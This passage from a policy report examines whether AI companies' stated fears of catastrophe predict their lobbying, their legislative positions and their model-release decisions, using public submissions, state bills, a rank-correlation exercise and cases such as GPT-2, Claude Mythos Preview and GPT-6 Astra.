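Carvão and colleagues do not report how often either model agreed with a human reader, and two models can agree because they make the same mistake. They also revised the instructions after comparing the models, so the 85 per cent agreement does not describe the final labels.

Even if the model applied every label correctly, the labels could not test whether fear of catastrophe predicts support for regulation, because their definitions combine beliefs with policies. Accelerationists are defined as wanting deregulation, and safety advocates as wanting safeguards. The model could describe an organisation that feared catastrophe but opposed regulation only by giving it two contradictory labels. The model also had to label a comment "national security hawk" if it emphasised American leadership in international competition, an emphasis the White House had more or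 less invited from everyone.

The team also read 45 replies closely. Sixteen came from Big Tech, five from smaller technology companies, four from venture capital, six from industry associations, three from companies outside technology, and eleven from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. Most of the industry wanted American leadership and light regulation. Advocacy for safety was "largely absent", and Carvão and colleagues single out Anthropic as the exception. They also call the chipmaker Intel a safety advocate because it recommended measures such as security features built into hardware. Intel sells such features, and they have little to do with preventing catastrophe.

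The Big Tech group includes Uber, Verizon and Lockheed Martin but not xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, so the close reading leaves out the one developer whose leaders openly dispute the danger. Investors expressed the plainest scepticism. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to spare developers "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear". It evidently thought the danger was exaggerated and opposed regulation, which is consistent with beliefs about danger shaping policy positions. But the firm's stakes in AI companies would lead it to oppose regulation whatever it believed.

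Some of the paper's quotations are also unreliable. Carvão and colleagues quote Anthropic as warning that the theft of one advanced model could "collapse the export control regime", but the wording in Anthropic's published submission is the milder "significantly harm". They also attribute the same phrase about voluntary standards to both Johnson & Johnson and the software company ServiceNow. The paper may have misattributed the phrase, or the two companies may have shared a draft, in which case their replies are not independent evidence.

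### What five developers asked for

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta all replied to the White House. The table's entries for what Google, Microsoft and Meta requested are based on Carvão and colleagues. A dash means that these researchers report no clear position.

| Company | Leaders signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk | Duties for developers | State laws | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
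| Anthropic | Yes | Required testing, if evidence shows critical national security risks | Silent | Export limits on certain weights |
| OpenAI | Yes | A "purely voluntary" partnership with government | Federal override of some state rules for companies that take part | Any controls should also help American models spread |
| Google | Yes, at Google DeepMind | Rules in proportion to the risk of each use | Federal override of laws affecting the most advanced models | – |
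| Microsoft | Yes | Risk-based rules for each sector, built on existing law | – | – |
| Meta | No | – | Federal override | No export controls on open weights |

Anthropic (2025) told the government that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. It recommended that the government keep its AI Safety Institute and build its own capacity to test models. If the evidence then showed critical national security risks, Anthropic said, "developers like Anthropic" should have to test for them. It also wanted tighter controls on advanced chips. Buyers in many countries could order about $40 million worth without review, and Anthropic asked the government to consider lowering that limit.

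Neither request would have burdened Anthropic much, because it already tested its models for these risks and chip controls would mainly slow its Chinese competitors. Anthropic also told officials that its own product was becoming more useful for weapons, which is better evidence of real concern, although it had already published that finding in February.

A week later, OpenAI (2025) warned against "layers of laws and bureaucracy" and counted 781 AI-related bills in state legislatures that year. It proposed a programme in which companies would share information about risks and capabilities, and the government would give them classified intelligence about threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Companies that joined would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of advanced models. OpenAI cited California's SB 1047, a safety bill for such models, as an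 example of these rules. A developer should have opposed this exchange if it was worried about AI's dangers and thought such rules would help, and welcomed it if it mainly wanted to avoid compliance costs.

OpenAI was more willing to restrict its foreign competitors. It suggested banning data centres in friendly countries from using Chinese-made equipment and any Chinese models that violate privacy or create security risks.

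Signing the 2023 Statement on extinction did not reliably predict whether a company would ask for binding safety rules. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed it less than two years before the submissions, but of the three companies, only Anthropic asked for such rules. OpenAI and Google asked the federal government to override state laws, as did Meta, where nobody in the leadership had signed.

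Business model was no better a predictor of which developers would accept new duties. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sold access to closed models, but only Anthropic proposed a testing requirement. Business model was a somewhat better predictor of positions on model weights. Meta gave its models away and opposed export controls on them, while Anthropic wanted limits on some weights. But OpenAI, which had much the same commercial reason as Anthropic to restrict free substitutes, called the choice between open and closed AI "a false choice", saying America needed both. It published the weights of gpt-oss-120b later that year.

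Amazon invested in Anthropic, a developer worried about the dangers of AI, but made different requests of governments. According to Carvão and colleagues, Amazon concentrated on power generation and transmission lines, and supported voluntary frameworks.

The submissions match how often leaders talk about the danger better than they match signatures. Anthropic's leaders talk about it most consistently, and Anthropic asked for the strictest rules of the five companies. But the Future of Life Institute made these ratings in 2026, after the companies had written to the White House, so the comparison doesn't show that the ratings could have predicted the submissions. Five companies is also a very small sample.

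In this submission, OpenAI argued that state laws would burden American companies but not Chinese ones, and that America's lead was already narrow. OpenAI's leaders could have feared catastrophe and still made this argument if they thought a Chinese lead was more dangerous than weak regulation. But a company that cared only about compliance costs would also have had good reason to make it. OpenAI has since endorsed Illinois's SB 315.

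The administration had asked how to preserve American dominance, and OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote about China, national security and American leadership. Neither mentioned extinction. Anthropic came closest to discussing the loss of human control when it proposed a study of how to keep "sufficient control over" systems that act with little supervision. Anthropic talks about catastrophe more often than this submission alone would suggest. Both companies were writing to the same officials, which can explain why they left extinction out but not why only Anthropic asked for required testing. After the White House published its plan, Anthropic welcomed much of it but kept pressing for strict export controls and transparency standards.

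Companies can also send different messages through different channels. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, sent its own reply on 14 March. It works on managing the most significant risks advanced AI poses to national security and public safety, so a member that said little about severe risks in its own letter may have left the subject to the Forum.

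### Whether businesses flood regulators with evidence

Some critics of the industry worry more about how much information companies supply than about what they ask for. If well-funded companies submit more technical material than anyone else can produce or check, regulators may come to depend on it, a problem known as information capture.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 American proceedings related to AI. They used a language model to extract each comment's cited sources, after testing its accuracy on documents they had labelled by hand. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Roughly half of the business comments cited the company's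 own work, but the other kinds of organisation cited their own work about as often.

When comments of equal length are compared, there is little sign that businesses overwhelm regulators with evidence, but they could still do so by writing longer comments. Businesses also sent 709 of the comments, more than any other group. Tran and colleagues add that the industry has much larger advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. The study did not record which policies each comment supported, so its data cannot show whether organisations that cited more evidence of danger wanted stricter rules.

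Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources and more than twice as many government sources as individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies argue informally and leave the legal and official evidence to the associations that represent them. An analyst who reads only a company's submission may therefore miss the most detailed part of its case.

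## Company positions on particular laws

When legislators publish a bill, every developer has the same text to respond to. A company can support the bill, support it on condition that legislators change it, oppose it, or say nothing, sometimes while a trade association it belongs to fights the bill. Companies join associations for many reasons, so an association's opposition may not reflect the view of each member. In 2024, Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against California's SB 1047 or belonged to groups that did, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. But Anthropic's own letters about the bill were much more favorable to it than the groups' campaign was.

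### Europe's AI Act and code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. While officials were drafting the Act, several developers tried to keep general-purpose models out of its "high-risk" category, which carries stricter duties. OpenAI argued for this in a paper sent to European officials in September 2022, about eight months before its leaders signed the Statement on AI Risk. TIME revealed the lobbying in June 2023.

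Each company's argument suited its business, judging by the positions collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025). OpenAI said that general-purpose models should not face strict duties unless someone adapted them for specific uses, and Google wanted the duties to apply further down the supply chain. Both companies sold models to customers, who would then have had to meet more of the duties themselves. Meta, which gave its models away, wanted an exemption for open-source systems. Mistral persuaded the French government to resist the rules. The institute found no public record of a position from Anthropic or xAI.

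In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signing is weak evidence that a company is concerned about catastrophe, since the Act binds these companies whether or not they sign. Mistral signed even though its chief executive dismisses warnings of extreme risk. As a European company that sells to European businesses and governments, it has a commercial reason to be on good terms with the regulator.

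### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was stricter than the state safety laws that followed it. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, about ten times the number used for the most advanced models of the time. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, submit to outside audits and be able to shut their models down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

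An early version came close to a licensing system. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed requiring developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing such a model. The open-source community feared that nobody could guarantee to shut down a model once other people had copies. To address this, the committee's amendments excluded modified copies outside the developer's control.

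The large developers still objected. Google registered its position as "oppose unless amended", and IBM opposed the bill outright. Meta registered "concerns", but it lobbied against the bill alongside other technology companies. LAist reported that Meta told lawmakers the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reports that Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter, but Microsoft told the broadcaster KQED that it had taken no position and would prefer a federal law.

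Anthropic took a middle position, saying in July that it would support the bill only if legislators made it less rigid. In August they adopted many of the company's amendments, which removed a proposed new regulator. The amendments also removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred, according to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*.

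In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. The company welcomed the requirement for every large developer to have a safety plan and be honest about it, but objected to the state's power to set binding requirements for auditors, the short deadlines for reporting incidents and whistleblower protections that it thought people could abuse. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* counts this as support in the end, though Anthropic did not ask Newsom to sign.

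Anthropic expected serious misuse of AI within perhaps one to three years, but wanted the state to do less before any harm occurred. It thought the science was too young for detailed rules and preferred to make developers liable if poor precautions led to a disaster. However, liability does less to deter a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

OpenAI wrote its own letter the same day to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that weapons risks were a national security matter that the federal government was better equipped to handle, and that state rules might drive developers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

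Like OpenAI, Anthropic thought that the federal government might, in theory, be the best place to handle such risks. But Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time, while OpenAI pointed to the federal bills it had endorsed. The companies could therefore have been equally worried about AI and still disagreed about SB 1047, because they expected different things of Congress. OpenAI's argument would also have suited a company that wanted no new obligations, since it directed legislators towards a law that did not yet exist.

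Elon Musk was the only head of a major American developer to back the bill without asking for changes. He called it "a tough call" and said California should "probably" pass it. Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also issued a statement supporting it (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024). Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He said it targeted models based on their size, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and might give the public a false sense of security.

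### SB 53

In 2025 Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't define which risks are too great or forbid developers to release anything.

Legislators weakened the bill further before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that the bill's supporters accepted to answer objections. The amendments, dated 5 September, dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic announced its support on 8 September. It was the first large AI company to back the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety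 Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. It is also the only major developer on the committee's list of supporters.

Anthropic told the committee that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that the company and many other developers already followed. It worried that without a law, competition would tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes and disclose less. But because the bill required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing, the company's support is weaker evidence of its motives than support for a more demanding law would be.

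Google and Meta left the public argument to trade associations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents both, joined the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet in opposing the bill unless legislators amended it. They objected, among other things, that the bill exempted small companies. They cited DeepSeek as proof that a small company could build a powerful and risky model, and wanted the law to depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's revenue.

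Critics accuse Anthropic of using regulation to burden start-ups, but it defended an exemption for them that associations representing its largest competitors attacked. The associations may have believed their argument, which a state working group had also made. They may also have expected more opposition to a bill that covered start-ups.

OpenAI's position is harder to classify. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records no public stance on SB 53 for OpenAI or Meta. But OpenAI had written to Newsom that "a patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without making anyone safer, and urged California to align its rules with federal and international ones. Some observers count that letter as opposition. Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction, but only after the legislature had passed it.

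### New York and federal pre-emption

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53 but began with harsher terms. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. None of the developers in the Future of Life Institute's records took a public position in its own name, though Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, criticised the bill. Google and Meta belonged to two groups that fought it, Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Meta also belonged to the AI Alliance, which wrote to state leaders opposing the bill.

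Companies were more open about whether federal law should override such state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI for years. OpenAI, Google and Meta all favoured pre-emption, arguing that companies could not easily follow fifty sets of rules. Lobbyists acting for Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, also supported pre-emption. Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, and xAI took no position.

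When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones. It had said much the same in its SB 1047 letter a year before, so the Future of Life Institute goes too far in suggesting that Anthropic departed from its earlier view. A company can prefer a federal law and still oppose an attempt to abolish state laws before a federal one exists. OpenAI, Google and Meta supported pre-emption of state laws when Congress had no comparable safety law ready, as one would expect if they were following their commercial interests.

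### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further than California by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, in addition to publishing a framework and reporting incidents. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the law takes effect in 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin in 2028. This would explain why Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, give the effective date as 1 January 2027, while Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, gives it as 1 January 2028.

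OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois SB 315. The trade groups mainly attacked its audit requirement. Bos (2026), testifying for NetChoice in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, called it "an impossible compliance obligation on an unrealistic timeline". TechNet said auditors would have to make subjective judgements because no national standards existed. The bill still passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

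Auditors under SB 315 check whether a developer has followed its own framework, but they do not judge whether the framework is good enough. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped to shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could pass an audit and still release something risky. A developer could therefore support SB 315 without giving anyone else the power to stop a release. SB 1047 might have given others that power through its ban on unreasonably risky models.

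OpenAI gave a practical reason for supporting the bill. Its vice-president for global policy, Ann O'Leary, said that the country should eventually have national standards, but that "in the absence of federal action" the three states were creating a nationwide approach (Beecher Local, *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern*, 2026). Legislators estimate that the three states account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market. Once California and New York had passed similar laws, a third modelled on them would add little to a company's costs apart from the audits. It might also help OpenAI by making other states less likely to pass different laws.

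Two other Californian bills concern the people who check developers' work. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private organisations certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. A company might want certification only for the legal protection, so support for SB 813 would be a poor measure of its willingness to accept restrictions.

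### Spending on elections

Companies and their executives also spend money to influence which legislators are elected. In August and September 2025, the technology industry announced three super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. Leading the Future reportedly had more than $100 million, and the OpenAI executives Greg Brockman and Chris Lehane were involved in it. Meta reportedly put tens of millions of dollars into each of the other two, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project. All three campaign for lighter regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

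Political spending splits the same way as positions on pre-emption, with Anthropic on one side and Meta and people from OpenAI on the other. But an executive's political activity is not company policy, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill the following spring. If Leading the Future's candidates win, OpenAI may get federal rules weaker than the state laws it has endorsed.

A donation costs more than a letter, but it can still be too small to show conviction. Anthropic's $20 million donation is about 0.06 per cent of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, and a company would spend that much to gain even a small commercial advantage from regulation.

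### Scoring the positions

A rough calculation can show how closely these positions follow what companies say about the danger. The scoring is this report's own illustration, and another analyst could fairly change several entries. A company scores +1 for supporting a restrictive measure, −1 for opposing it and 0 for a mixed position. Pre-emption is scored in reverse, so opposing it scores +1. A dash means the company took no clear position, and "T" means it opposed the measure only through trade groups. Both count as blanks.

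| Developer | EU AI Act | EU code | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Pre-emption | RAISE Act | SB 315 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | – | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | – | +1 | 0.8 |
| OpenAI | −1 | +1 | −1 | – | −1 | – | +1 | −0.2 |
| Google DeepMind | −1 | +1 | −1 | T | −1 | T | T | −0.5 |
| xAI | – | 0 | +1 | – | – | – | – | 0.5 |
| Meta | −1 | −1 | −1 | T | −1 | T | T | −1 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | None |
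| Mistral | −1 | +1 | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

Google DeepMind's row includes positions taken by Google. xAI's score for SB 1047 relies on Musk's post, because he controls the company.

DeepSeek has no average score because it took no recorded position on any of the seven measures. To keep all seven companies in the calculation, this report assumes that DeepSeek's average is 0. It then ranks the companies in three ways: by how strongly their leaders stress the danger, using the classes from the first section, by how little they rely on open weights, and by their average score. Tied companies each get the average of the places they occupy.

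| Developer | Stated view (rank) | Weights it published for most of 2022–2026 (rank) | Rank by average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Often (1) | None (1) | 1 |
| OpenAI | Sometimes (3) | Some secondary or older models (3) | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | Sometimes (3) | Some secondary or older models (3) | 6 |
| xAI | Sometimes (3) | Some secondary or older models (3) | 2 |
| Meta | Rarely (5.5) | Main models (6) | 7 |
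| DeepSeek | Rarely (5.5) | Main models (6) | 3.5 |
| Mistral | Disputes (7) | Main models (6) | 3.5 |

A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they have no tendency to rise or fall together and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If v is a company's rank by stated view and s its rank by score, and the average rank is 4, then

correlation = Σ(v − 4)(s − 4) / √[Σ(v − 4)² × Σ(s − 4)²] = 10.25 / √(25.5 × 27.5) = 0.39

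With seven companies, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that unrelated rankings would produce one that strong less than 5 per cent of the time. The correlation of 0.39 is well below that. The table below gives the correlation with some companies left out, and compares how well stated views and reliance on closed weights predict the same scores.

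| Companies included | Correlation with stated view | Correlation with closed weights | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| All except Anthropic | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| All except DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| All except Anthropic and DeepSeek | 0.11 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Anthropic accounts for nearly all of the link between stressing AI's danger and supporting restriction. Among the other six companies, those that stress the danger more were no more supportive of restriction. Leaving only DeepSeek, whose score is assumed, out of the full seven raises the correlation, but it stays below the threshold, which is higher for six companies than for seven.

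Reliance on closed weights predicts the scores slightly better than stated views do, but with only seven companies the difference is not meaningful. The two predictors also rank the companies almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. They differ only on Mistral, which ranks below Meta and DeepSeek on stated views but ties with them on open weights. No statistical method could separate the influence of belief from that of the business model for these companies.

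Most of the debatable entries make little difference. If Google's trade groups' opposition counts as its own, Google's average falls to −0.71, which is still above Meta's −1, so the ranking doesn't change. The ranking also stays the same if OpenAI's letter to Newsom counts as opposition to SB 53, or if Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 counts as full support. xAI's entries matter more because it has only two scores. Without Musk's post, its average falls to 0 and the correlation with stated view drops from 0.39 to 0.27.

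Like the comparison with the White House submissions, the calculation is not a forecast, because the classes of stated view date from mid-2026.

### OpenAI and Musk on SB 1047

OpenAI's stated view of the danger does not easily explain its opposition to SB 1047. In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to a Senate committee an agency to license the most capable AI systems, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and mandatory independent audits. Fifteen months later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have created no licensing agency and let developers design most of their own tests.

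OpenAI could answer that Altman had asked for a federal agency, not a Californian one. That was plausible in 2024, and the company did base its letter on the case for federal control. But by 2026 it was endorsing a state law, even though Congress still hadn't passed a federal one. Either it had given up waiting, as O'Leary's statement implies, or it had objected to SB 1047 more because of what the bill required. The Illinois law requires less, since it doesn't ban risky releases. OpenAI's leaders had also become more alarmed by the autumn of 2026, though Altman's strongest warnings came after the company had endorsed the Illinois bill. With so many changes in two years, nobody outside the company can tell which ones mattered.

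OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 fits the simple commercial explanation that companies dislike laws that bind them better than it fits a simple theory of regulatory capture. The bill largely exempted small companies, and it worried developers of open models, who competed with OpenAI for customers. A closed developer might have welcomed a law that made free substitutes riskier to publish. OpenAI evidently expected its own costs to exceed any such gain, or did not think about the bill in those terms.

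Musk's support for SB 1047 looks like the opposite case, because belief in the danger explains it better than xAI's direct costs do. He said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, and the bill would have applied to xAI if it trained a large enough model. But he was also a rival of OpenAI, and TechCrunch reported his post supporting the bill five days after OpenAI had come out against it. He gave up little by supporting it, and doing so put him on the side of the public safety campaign and against his competitor.

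Musk's later record does little to show which of these explanations is right. xAI took no public position on SB 53, the RAISE Act, pre-emption or SB 315, although Musk kept warning that AI could kill everyone. If his fear of AI had been enough to make xAI support regulation, the company would probably have endorsed at least SB 53, which was much less demanding than the bill he had backed a year earlier.

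## Release decisions and safety commitments across companies

A company's release decisions should be better evidence of what it believes than its letters to legislators, because it gives up sales as soon as it withholds a model but may never have to comply with a bill it supports. This assumes that outsiders can work out what the company gave up and what it got in return.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for withholding the full model. The company instead published a version 8 per cent of the size. MIT Technology Review reported that in May OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time while selected research institutions studied the full model.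 OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI found no malicious use of the GPT-2 versions it had published, although its partners confirmed that the model's text could be as credible as New York Times articles. By then, five other groups had replicated the complete model and only some of them also chose a staged release, so OpenAI could delay public access by months but not prevent it.

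The delay cost OpenAI almost nothing in sales, because it had no model to sell until 2020. The delay also drew heavy press coverage, and critics accused the company of hyping an ordinary advance. OpenAI was looking for investors at the time, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The decision shows that people at OpenAI took misuse seriously before they had customers, but not that they would have given up revenue for the sake of caution.

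### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said the model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It wanted to give the software industry time to prepare before other developers' models could find such flaws too. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model could write working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for under $50 a run.

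In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi calls Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from the public entirely. He thinks OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it did not know what the model might do, whereas Anthropic withheld Mythos because it knew that anyone with a credit card could have used it to attack nearly all the world's software.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and says more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The company later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

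Participants paid $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, together about 0.3 per cent of its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Its main cost was the lost revenue from everyone else, which outsiders cannot calculate without knowing how many customers would have accepted the price.

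Anthropic gave up only about two months of general sales. In June it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale alongside a new restricted model, Mythos 5. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the two were identical except that Fable would not answer prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation, and gave worse answers about building advanced AI. Anthropic charged a premium for Fable, which cost around half as much as Mythos Preview but twice as much as the company's previous flagship. The government soon interrupted sales of Fable with its export-control order. Some of the safeguards also benefit Anthropic commercially. Distillation, for example, means training one model on another's answers, which is a cheap way for a competitor to copy it.

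OpenAI told investors that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer Mythos widely, according to Adepu in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*. OpenAI had an interest in saying this about a competitor, but a company short of chips would also have reason to present the shortage as caution.

A shortage of computing power could explain why the public got no access in April, but not why Anthropic kept restricting its later Mythos models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes that model as the same underlying system as Fable 5.2, the version with safeguards that Anthropic built for wider release. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68 per cent less than Mythos Preview, yet only vetted organisations can use it. Vetting customers saves little computing power if everyone else can use the same system with safeguards.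 Anthropic must have kept the restriction for some other reason, such as the model's danger or fear of how officials would respond to an attack.

Anthropic's safety framework did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic said in the system card, which records the model's test results, that the decision did not stem from the framework. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, alleges that the company missed a disclosure that the framework did require. The restriction therefore depended on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders, which is where one would expect their view of the danger to matter most.

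### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework played a larger part in its decision about GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

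The framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model, both during development and before release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it built them, and paused some training. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to limit its strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the American government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them.

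OpenAI probably lost less from this restriction than it seems. Fortune also reports that the company sees sales of cyber defence as a critical revenue stream and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. The defenders it approved were the customers it already wanted, and it could hardly have sold openly to attackers. Its earlier programme for vetted defenders, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, came with $10 million in credits, a tenth of what Anthropic offered. OpenAI probably lost more from the delay and the safeguards, which it expected to interrupt some legitimate work. It gave up more when it later shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

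| Release | Stated reason | Who got full access first | Revenue given up | What the company gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Malicious use of generated text | Selected research institutions | Almost none | Press coverage and research on misuse |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | About two months of general sales | Well-known partners and a reputation for unusual capability |
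| Astra's strongest cyber functions, September 2026 | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | A small group of testers | Some delayed sales, and cyber work for unapproved users | Closer ties with security customers |

Anthropic's leaders talk about catastrophe more often than OpenAI's, yet the two companies have much the same release policy. Both sell a general model and vet the people who want its most dangerous functions. A company could adopt that policy without believing in catastrophic risk, because if customers used its model to shut down hospitals, lawsuits and government orders would follow within weeks. Limited release of a hacking tool is therefore weak evidence that a company fears extinction or loss of control. A better test would be whether a developer that dismisses those fears restricts a model as good at hacking as Mythos.

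### Who publishes weights

Decisions about open weights can reveal more, because some developers' views of the danger point one way and their business models the other.

In a July 2024 open letter, Mark Zuckerberg gave mostly commercial reasons for releasing Meta's Llama models openly. "Selling access to AI models isn't our business model," he wrote, so giving Llama away did not undercut the company's revenue. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as Meta had depended on Apple's phones, and argued that open models would be safer. In an interview that year, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, he also said that he lay awake worrying about an untrustworthy actor having a very strong AI, and that it made sense to focus on bioweapons.

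By July 2025 Zuckerberg was writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source". In 2026 Meta sold access to its flagship model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights, then published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. Greater caution could explain this, since Alexandr Wang, who had warned about bioweapons, was by then in charge of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Revenue could also explain it, because publishing Muse Spark's weights would have undercut Meta's sales of access to the model. By Zuckerberg's own 2024 argument, that was reason enough to withhold them. Because Meta's commercial plans changed along with its leadership, the case isn't a clean test of whether beliefs about danger affect release decisions.

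xAI has published model weights despite its founder Elon Musk's warnings about the dangers of AI. It released Grok-1 in March 2024, just over two weeks after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission, and Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Publishing Grok-1 helped Musk present himself as more open than OpenAI, and it fits his old argument that spreading AI widely prevents anyone from monopolising it. Neither release gave away xAI's best work. Grok-1 was a raw model that had finished training five months earlier, and xAI had already launched Grok 4 when it published Grok 2.5. The releases therefore don't contradict Musk's fears about stronger models.

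Competition seems to have prompted OpenAI to release open weights again. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness. That summer he postponed the planned release for more safety tests, saying that weights cannot be taken back. OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below the "High" level in its framework. It published the original model's weights on 5 August and released the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model two days later. Concern about misuse affected how OpenAI released the open model and which model it chose, but did not prevent the release.

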